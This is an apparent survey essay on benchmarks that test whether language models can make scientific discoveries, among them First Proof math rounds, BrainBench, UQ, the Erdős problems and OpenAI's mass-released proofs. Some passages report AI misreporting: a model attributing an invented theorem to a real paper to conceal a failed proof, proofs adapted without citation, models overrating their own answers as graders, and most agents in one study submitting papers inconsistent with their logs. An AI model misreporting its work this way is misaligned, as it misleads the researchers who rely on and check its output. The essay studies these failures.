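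Sehwag and colleagues quizzed each model on the listed facts and found that it already knew more than 70% of them. When they removed the facts a model knew, nearly every model did worse than with the full list. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the models which facts were relevant, and the person who chose those facts had read the result. Most models did worse with a list they had written themselves than with no list. Choosing the relevant facts was also the hard part of Swanson's fish-oil inference.

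### Choosing between two abstracts

Two years earlier, models had seemed far better at predicting experiments. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test made from 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. For each abstract, they created a second version with the same background and methods but different results, for instance by turning a decrease into an increase or swapping the roles of two brain regions. Models and human experts then had to pick the real abstract from each pair. Models averaged 81.4% and the 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The human average was 66.2% among the fifth of participants who reported the most expertise on an item.

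The models never stated a choice. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each version was to the model, a quantity called perplexity:

PPL(X) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier text) )

Here t is the length of the abstract in tokens (words or pieces of words), and p is the probability the model gives to each token given the tokens before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the size of the gap counted as its confidence. The models chose correctly more often when the gap was larger, so by this measure they were well calibrated. A model's internal probabilities can carry information that is missing from the ratings it writes down, so this finding is consistent with the SciPredict result.

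Choosing a finding is also much easier than producing one. A real abstract names the brain regions, the measurements and the pattern of results, and the model only has to pick it over one alternative. In the SciPredict task about fear in mice, the model has to write out all seven parts of the result without any options to choose from.

Editing errors can also reveal which text was altered. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 extra test pairs and gave it a list of mistakes to avoid. If an edit changes "decreases" to "increases" but a later sentence still mentions "this decrease", anyone can tell that the text was altered. Replacing "decline" with "enhancement" leaves "a" where "an" is needed. Some of GPT-4's earlier attempts had contradicted the abstract's own conclusion. Human experts and GPT-4 checked the pairs for such errors.

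The opening sentences of an abstract may also hint at the real result, and this subtler clue is harder to remove. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and they choose the opening to lead up to it. The altered version keeps that opening but changes the result, so the two may fit together less well. Luo and colleagues found that models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, and took this as strong evidence that the models were combining the results with the background and methods. They probably were, but a model that only detected a poor fit between the opening and the result would show the same drop.

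Memorisation is a less likely explanation. Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that even models trained on reversed text excelled at BrainBench. A model can therefore succeed with a good statistical sense of which statements belong together, without working forwards from a method to its result. That sense may still include real regularities about the brain.

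### Judging claims one at a time

*ScienceMeter* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could judge claims from papers more recent than the models' knowledge. A language model wrote two claims for each paper, one that the paper supports and one on the same topic that it does not. The tested model saw only one claim, without the paper, and had to say whether the paper supported it, with no second claim for comparison. In a harder version, the model saw only the paper's subject and had to write a claim that the paper would support.

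An answer counted only if the model also seemed confident. For the judging task, the researchers decided this by a majority vote of three checks: whether the model asked for more information, whether it gave the same answer to three paraphrases, and whether GPT-4o rated it as sounding sure. The best method of updating models with recent papers reached 37.7% on future claims, averaged over both tasks and ten fields. This figure isn't comparable with the 50% expected from guessing, because it is the share of claims that went from unknown to correct after the update, and correct answers given without confidence don't count. The two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 32B, were small and are now old.

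*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, a stronger model, on several kinds of question about the same advances. On advances after its training cutoff, the model chose the correct approach from four options 79% of the time. When it had to propose an approach itself, it averaged 5.0 out of 10, and 3.3 for how closely the proposal matched what the scientists had done. On yes-or-no questions about whether a stated advance would happen by a certain date, it scored 49%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

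Some of the yes-or-no questions contained altered findings, similar to those in BrainBench. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to a real finding that certain drugs strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening side effects. It answered "yes" to an altered version in which the pain relief did not improve. Its reason for answering "no" to the real finding was that such a specific result was unlikely to be published by the deadline. This is a sensible way to forecast publications, so the 49% partly measures how well the model predicts what scientists will publish by the deadline.

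### Newer models and fresh experiments

Most of the papers behind SciPredict are now too old to test current models. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) by running new experiments. They had language models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, ran the changed programs, and asked five models to predict the new scores from the code and a description of each change.

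Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Predicting how much the score would change was harder. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49, where 1 means the predictions and results lie exactly on a straight line and 0 means they are unrelated. Its R² ranged from 0.94 on detecting toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

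Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because Opus 5.5's predictions rise by only 0.61 units for each unit of actual change, and the other models' predictions rise by less. But a good forecaster who is unsure should predict less than the full size of the largest changes. For ideal forecasts, this slope would equal R². Opus 5.5's slope is higher than its R² of 0.49, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large. When it predicted a change of a given size, the real change was on average about 80% as large (0.49 divided by 0.61).

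This experiment also allows a more direct check on the predictability ceiling. Bansal and colleagues had two different models carry out the same 66 ideas, and 58 of them gave nearly the same result both times, so differences in how the models wrote the code can't explain most of the forecasters' error. More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49, so at the lower setting it predicted much less than it could have from the same information.

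Training on past results may help too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a small model had to predict which of two research ideas would perform better, and training raised its accuracy from 20% to 77%. The starting score is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain may have come from learning to give a valid answer.

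The 82% accuracy for direction may be partly due to how Bansal and colleagues collected their ideas. To balance good and bad outcomes, they asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. They wanted plausible proposals rather than sabotage, and many changes had the opposite effect to the one intended. Even so, a change meant to make the score worse may look like a bad idea, so its direction would be easier to guess than that of a change a researcher hoped would work.

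## Research problems whose solutions are kept private

Mathematicians often have results they have proved but not yet published. These work well in a discovery test because the answers are known, but no model can have read them, whatever its training cutoff. The predictability ceiling can't explain a model's failure here, as it can in SciPredict, because the existing proof shows that reasoning alone can reach the answer.

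The main test of this kind is First Proof, which a group of mathematicians started in early 2026. They collect problems that specialists have solved in their own research, let AI systems attempt them, and only then release the solutions. They have held three rounds, in February, June and October.

### The first round

On 5 February 2026, the group's 11 members posted ten problems and encrypted the answers. Each problem was a lemma, a small theorem used to prove a larger one, from a paper its author had not yet released. The human proofs were at most five pages long. Anyone could attempt the problems with any AI system for about a week before the organisers released the solutions.

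The organisers had already tried the problems on public models, and *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best answers they got. The models confidently produced a proof for every problem, but only the proofs of problems 9 and 10 were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

OpenAI did better with an unreleased model that was still in training. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least five of the model's proofs have a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had originally included its proof of problem 2 among these, but withdrew that claim after mathematicians examined it. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent for mathematics, appeared to solve six problems, although experts disagreed about one of them. Together the two companies solved as many as eight problems,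 at least partially. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that outside groups using public models added only one problem to the organisers' two.

It is hard to say how much of this gap came from better models. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda writes that the submissions sometimes mixed AI and human work. The introduction published with it objects that such human help was against the rules. Google said that nobody had intervened in Aletheia's work, but the organisers could not check this.

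For some problems, OpenAI also had people choose the best of several attempts to submit. If a model has a 30% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, someone who makes four attempts and can recognise a correct proof will have one 76% of the time. An early version of OpenAI's model solved problems 9 and 10, and its researchers counted at least three more successes as training continued. OpenAI's total therefore combines results from successive versions of a model with some human guidance, whereas the organisers tested public models working alone.

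### A more controlled second round

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) asked mathematicians in many fields for problems that needed an unusual idea and had an unpublished proof of up to eight pages. An expert checked each human proof. The contributors also wrote down in advance what was new in their argument and how hard it had been to find.

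Contributors could discuss their problems with a model only through a service that promised not to retain any data, because a company could otherwise have kept a question and used it in training. They tried the problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers eventually used. The organisers dropped two other candidate problems because a model either immediately reduced the problem to a published result or found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

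Gilbert, who contributed a problem, says in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidates at this stage. The models struggled with one step of her proof, but OpenAI's rapid progress in combinatorics over the next few months made her expect that they would soon manage it. Her problem went into a separate set for the public to try. Because the organisers screened for problems that models found difficult, a model could probably prove a larger share of lemmas from ordinary research than the final score suggests.

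They tested four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to draft, check and improve an answer. Two of them mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro: ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The third, Princeton's Momus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and received no human help. The test allowed only publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia.

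In *ProofCouncil* (2026), one copy of a model acts as an author and another as a critic. The instructions tell the author to revise the proof after each round of criticism and to keep notes on useful lemmas and failed approaches. When the main model was stuck, it could also consult other companies' models.

Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to referee the answers, with two or three assigned to each answer. They saw a random animal name in place of the system's name. They graded each answer as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The organisers used their reports to decide the final grade. The first two grades counted as a pass.

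The important boundary was between minor and major revisions. Referees classed a gap in an answer as a minor revision if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and would not need to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded lower than minor revisions, even if its writing or citations were terrible.

### Results by problem

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
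|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
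| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids and tropical geometry | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passed | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil did best, with six passes. It might have scored seven, but errors on OpenAI's servers prevented it from answering problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved that problem, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other one. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, also gives the best score as six or seven, and explains that some answers were borderline.

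One of the six passes needs qualification. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities *p* an inequality about weighted random sums always holds. The contributors had proved only that it holds for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and for a second family of the form 2/*k*, and found counterexamples for every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees considered this result correct and new, but neither it nor the human solution fully answers the question.

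The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at about 41 times the cost. Extra computation helped ProofCouncil, but it does not always lead to more solved problems. Momus's single pass is hard to interpret because its developers found signs that technical faults had corrupted at least four of its model calls.

The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, and two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. Problem 4 had taken its contributor, Larry Guth, about two weeks while he also worked on other things. No system solved it, although ProofCouncil found some of the ideas. Problem 7 matched expectations better, since its contributors had found a counterexample within a few hours and all four systems found one too.

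Closeness to earlier work seems to explain more. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggests that the unsolved problems were further from the existing literature in their subject or ideas. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team found that the systems sometimes lacked one unexpected idea, and at other times had the right approach but failed to work out the details.

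The headline of Castelvecchi's article goes beyond the evidence, because First Proof had no human baseline. Every problem had a human solution because the organisers required one, but they did not ask any mathematician to attempt all ten in 24 hours. A mathematician working outside their own field would probably have solved very few.

Checking the answers was a large part of the work. Referees noticed that the systems explained routine steps at length and the hardest ones only briefly. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that the organisers considered the difficulty of checking one of their main findings. A model that produces six correct proofs and four convincing false ones may save a mathematician little time if each proof takes hours to check.

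### The October round

First Proof (2026) published the results of a third round on 14 October. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long, and referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness score ran from −1 to 1. A missing answer scored 0, and a wrong one could score below that. An answer counted as correct if its score averaged at least 0.5.

| System | Main models | Problems correct |
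|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Siege, a harness supplied by Anthropic, submitted answers to only five. Humanize used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and referees found major errors in all its answers.

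GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for the whole set. ProofCouncil got two more answers correct but cost $1,888, about 52 times as much. MerLean again shows that a harness doesn't guarantee an improvement, since it used the same base model as OpenAI's entry but solved three fewer problems.

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each got two more correct answers than in June. ProofCouncil's gain appears to include the problem it lost to server errors. The improvement is encouraging but hard to measure, because ten problems are a small sample and the second set was different. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two rounds because the scoring rules also changed.

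Rerunning an old round would keep the problems the same, but their solutions are now public. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, gave the June problems to a new harness in September and recorded nine full solutions and one partial one. They blocked web access so the system couldn't look up the answers. A language model, rather than expert referees, checked the proofs, which makes the evidence weaker. In a related experiment, models checking their own work rejected only 3 of 831 intermediate results. A fresh copy of the model then rejected 20 of the 206 it reviewed.

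First Proof plans another round for the first half of January 2027, with open-weight models in a separate test.

### Private answers with public parts

Even when a solution is kept private, the ideas it relies on can already be public. In the first round, a proof nearly identical to the solution of problem 9 turned out to be public already. A sketch for problem 1 was available in an archived copy of a contributor's website, but the models couldn't fill in its gaps.

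Two models solved Kolda's problem, number 10, with a technique that her solution didn't use, and neither cited a source. Their answers were so similar that she became suspicious, and she eventually found the technique in a published paper. Both of the organisers' successes in February were therefore closely connected to existing work, although the models still had to recognise that a known technique would help with problem 10, while problem 9 had a nearly complete proof they could copy.

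Problem 2 in the June round is the clearest example of a partly public answer. In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof of a conjecture that a strip of paper must be at least √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he asked for a proof of the same bound for a strip made of triangles that can stretch and shrink. A solver couldn't simply quote his theorem, but could adapt its proof.

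Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The three systems that passed all adapted his proof. ProofCouncil's answer followed parts of it line by line and used the same labels, but did not cite it. The UCLA answer cited older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited his paper only as background to a different part of the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

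Using published work is acceptable, but the missing citations hide how much of the work was new. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 11 of the 17 passing answers in June. On problem 1, they suspected that two systems had borrowed a technique from the logician Daniel Turetsky, but they couldn't tell whether the systems had drawn on his work or found the same argument independently.

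Incorrect citations can also conceal a failure. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers and deduced the answer from that theorem in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the model was supposed to prove.

ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5 is much better evidence of derivation. The question was whether a heat equation with random noise and a sharp push at zero can settle into more than one long-term pattern. The people who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks and specialists with different skills to solve it. ProofCouncil used a known tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, differently from the human proof and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the answer essentially flawless and considered the argument new.

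Citations had improved by October, when referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. Both systems could search the web. Jiang and colleagues ran their harness on the October problems with GPT-6 Astra and no web access. It solved eight within the time limit and a ninth after they extended it, so a high score may not require web search. However, a language model graded these results by comparing their conclusions with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs.

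The same issue arose in biology in February 2025, when Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had been studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. These elements make their own protein shell but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. The team wanted to know why the same elements turn up in many species. Their unpublished answer was that the shells can acquire tails from different phages, which lets the elements enter different hosts. The co-scientist ranked this hypothesis first after about two days.

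*New Scientist* then pointed out that the system had received a paper the team published in 2023, whose title already stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread. Penadés replied that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together. At the time of the 2023 paper, the team thought an element could take tails only from phages in the same cell. The idea that it could also pick them up outside the cell, from phages of other species, came later.

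The hypothesis still counts as a discovery by Swanson's standard, and it explained something that the 2023 paper had not. But that paper had reduced the problem to a much smaller step. Comparing the co-scientist's two days with the laboratory's years of work is also misleading, because the co-scientist only had to propose the hypothesis, while the laboratory had to find out whether it was true.

### Physics and other sciences

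Two other benchmarks use original research questions but don't require anyone to referee long proofs. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) introduced 71 challenges that physicists wrote from their own research. Each has a final answer, such as a number, a formula or a short program, that a computer can check. When CritPt came out that September, the best model without tools scored below 6%, and access to code raised the best score to about 10%.

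OpenAI's FrontierScience, released in December 2025, includes 60 research tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. Scientists wrote each task to resemble a problem they might meet in their own work, along with a ten-point rubric. A judge model scores the answers, which need at least seven points to pass. GPT-5.2 passed 25% of the research tasks, compared with 77% of the benchmark's short-answer, olympiad-style questions. These are launch scores for models that predate GPT-6, so they are a poor guide to current systems' abilities. OpenAI also published the 60 research tasks, so newer models may have been trained on them.

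## Problems that nobody has solved

If nobody has solved a problem, a model can't have read the solution in a preprint or search result. The problem also remains usable as a test when developers move their training cutoffs forward. But graders have no reference answer, so they have to judge each proposed solution on its merits, which can take as much expertise as the research itself.

A model's failure on an open problem is also harder to interpret than a failure in First Proof, where every problem had a human proof. An open conjecture may be false, or may need ideas that nobody will have for decades.

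### Unanswered questions from the web

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the *UQ* benchmark from unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They narrowed about 3 million questions from 80 sites to 500 in three stages.

Simple rules narrowed the pool first. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers, and rank in the top tenth of its site's unanswered questions by votes. It also needed a minimum number of views and votes, which varied by site. These rules favoured questions that many people had seen and wanted answered, and left 33,916. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and a second model, o4-mini, assessed the question together with the attempt. A question passed if o4-mini rated it clear, objective and solvable in principle, and estimated at most a 40% chance that the attempt was correct and at most a 70% chance that an expert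 could solve it. Human reviewers chose the final 500 from the 7,685 questions that passed.

Many of the mathematical questions call for a proof, while some of the science-fiction ones ask for the title of a book from part of its plot. Somebody presumably knows that title but never saw the question, so a model that found it would have searched successfully without producing new knowledge. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may be open only for lack of attention, and that a model with good web search might settle them quickly.

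### Screening answers with other models

Experts could not read every answer, so Nie and colleagues first screened the answers with systems of language models, which they call validators. Their default validator runs three checks on each answer. First, a model infers from the answer what question it seems to address and compares this with the real question. Second, the model looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic. Third, it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The model runs each check three times, and an answer moves on only if it passes every time.

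Nie and colleagues needed questions with known answers to measure how well validators work, so they took 500 answers that models had given to questions from Humanity's Last Exam and hid the reference answers from the validators. The most precise validator, which required two models to agree, classified 85.4% of the answers correctly. The published percentages imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so a validator that rejected every answer would have done better, at 87%.

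Precision is more informative here. Of the 40 answers the validator approved, 16 were correct, a precision of 40%, compared with 13% for picking answers at random. An expert who read only the approved answers would find correct ones about three times as often as with random picking, but would miss the other 49 correct answers.

Validators also ranked models unreliably. When given simple instructions, models used as validators tended to overrate their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six validators, and four of the five came first with at least one of them. They concluded that people would have to confirm the answers before comparing the models.

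On the 500 unsolved questions, o3-pro did best, with 75 answers that passed the default validator. Across all eight models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. By 22 September 2025, experts or the people who had asked the questions had checked 91 of these and accepted answers to ten. Six of the ten were in mathematics, and the others were in physics, programming, statistics and the history of computing. Many of the rejected answers cited nonexistent references that the validator had not detected.

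Ten out of 91 is 11%, well below the same validator's 31% precision on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of the gap may come from the order in which people checked the answers. It is usually quicker to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so the 53 unchecked questions may include a larger share of correct answers.

These counts are more than a year old, and o3-pro is far behind current models. Nie and colleagues set up a public website where experts could keep reviewing answers, and they planned to replace questions as people solved them. The larger changes since then have come from mathematics, where problems are better documented and answers are easier to check.

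### When "unsolved" means "not found"

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and many are still open. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and records which are solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

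Bloom called this a misrepresentation. When his website listed a problem as open, it meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved it. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found such papers. Weil deleted his post.

The search was useful because it found solutions that the list's maintainer had missed. But it didn't test whether GPT-5 could derive new results. The answers had been public long before OpenAI trained the model, so GPT-5 may have already seen them.

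Other lists have the same weakness. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, as judged by language models. Only 148 of its 500 entries have dated notes on their status, and the list carries a warning that it is not a fresh literature review. It marks 243 problems as open with some cases already solved, so a model could seem to make progress by proving a known case.

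A tester can reduce this risk by searching for published solutions before using a problem and again after a model answers it. The second search is often easier because the answer contains technical terms and intermediate results that the problem does not. In First Proof, Kolda found the published source of the models' technique only after seeing their answers.

AI systems later solved many Erdős problems that really were open. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof for number 1196 on Bloom's website, which is about primitive sets (sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another). Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture of Erdős's, thought the proof belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* described answers to Erdős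 problems as AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

### The autumn of 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt.

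According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems in the release and settled special cases of another 27%. Ninety of the problems were on the ProofAtlas list. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single exception, and most of the rest were general proofs. An average result took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro uses, which Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, cost $100 to $1,000.

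The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in thin, narrowing regions along the strip's edges. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no zero in the strip has a real part below 1/8 either. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The proof was an exception to the single-prompt procedure and probably took far more than three hours of computing.

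The full Riemann hypothesis followed about six weeks later. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved it on 20 November with the help of internal Claude models. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

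djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

These results are much stronger evidence of derivation than a correct answer to a question from a recent paper. Many specialists knew the literature on the most famous problems thoroughly, so they would almost certainly have known of a published solution. The proofs still draw on earlier work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that two of OpenAI's solutions use a technique of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field. He and Sabine Braun had used it in one paper, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and the two problems as different as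 they could be. The solutions apply a published technique to problems that had no published solution, so they combine existing knowledge in the way Swanson had in mind, though the task was far more demanding than linking fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome.

The release is less useful as a measurement of ability. OpenAI made progress on about 9% of its 4,000 problems and fully solved about 6%, but nobody knows how many of the others anyone could solve today. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but we can't tell whether the lower rate means anything without knowing how hard each set of problems was. OpenAI also published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't repeat most of the experiment. Epoch AI, a research institute, has a more conventional benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which tests models on a chosen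 set of unsolved research problems.

### Why proofs are easier to check than studies

Grading 722 papers by hand would have overwhelmed the referees who graded First Proof, but computers can do much of the work. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof precisely enough for a program to check every step. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. In a later count, in November 2026, the Xena Project found checkable proof code for about 45% of the papers.

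A program can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean, for example, 2 minus 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they can't be negative. A conjecture about differences between numbers could therefore become a different, much easier one when it is formalized. Four days after the release, nobody had compared all of OpenAI's formal statements with the original problems. This comparison is much less work than checking the proofs. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses the standard definition in Lean's mathematical library, so there is little room for a mistake.

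People have to check the papers that have no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of its papers within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs. Some proofs also depend on others. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader has to check three papers.

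Models can now do more of the translation into Lean themselves, and *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported in November 2026 that this is changing mathematics. However, Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems but has stated only 1,939 of them in Lean.

Mathematicians may still have a lot to do after they get a correct proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that people could use the ideas in the 372 results for all sorts of new things once they understood them. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't provide that understanding. Graders of a discovery test still need to establish correctness first.

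Proofs are unusually suitable for testing whether language models can derive new knowledge, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. A reader doesn't have to trust the author or know how the author found the argument, since a step that began as a lucky guess can still be valid.

A grader cannot verify the results of a computational study from its text alone. Suppose a paper reports that a method had an average error of 0.045 over ten runs. The grader needs the code and the records of the runs to check that somebody carried out ten runs with the stated settings and copied the right number into the paper, and may have to repeat the runs on expensive hardware. Even an exact repetition would show only that the program produces that number. Specialists would still have to decide whether the experiment was a fair test of the hypothesis, and they may disagree.

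### Fifteen unfinished research projects

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried to grade such studies without a reference answer. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all with current or former posts at US national laboratories, and asked them to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Each follow-up had to require only computation, be unpublished as far as the scientist knew, and be worth publishing if done well. This produced 15 research directions in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science.

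Some directions have a clear target, such as finding a way to train a model of the forces between atoms with fewer random samples and no loss of quality. About half are more exploratory. In one of these, the agent has to decide which experiments would show how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

The scientists also set the conditions for a successful paper. An AI agent turned their answers into detailed instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to its drafts. Each agent under test received the original paper, its code and data, and the instructions, which stated all the conditions. It had to submit a new paper with its code and experiment logs.

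The rubrics cover three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper is honest about the work, so that its numbers match the logs and its description matches the code.
- **Completeness:** the agent has supplied everything required, such as a plan written before the final experiments or a log for each training run.
- **Sufficiency:** the work reaches the scientific standard that the scientist set.

For each condition, Lee and colleagues calculated the share of rubric items that a submission passed:

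p = items passed / items in the condition

A submission meets a condition under strict grading only if p = 1, while lenient grading requires only p ≥ 0.9. The main score is the share of submissions that meet all three conditions under strict grading.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, which made 135 submissions. They had no time limit, could use the internet, and had eight high-end graphics processors for six of the projects. Because agents often stopped too early, Lee and colleagues restarted them up to five times and asked them to review their work. GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and an item counted as passed if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

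None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one was complete, and none reached the scientist's standard under strict grading. The table shows the four agents that met the most direction-specific items (those for completeness and sufficiency). Its last four columns count submissions out of 15.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Direction-specific items passed | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
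|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.77% | 83.62% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.38% | 80.00% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.73% | 74.89% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.50% | 71.00% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

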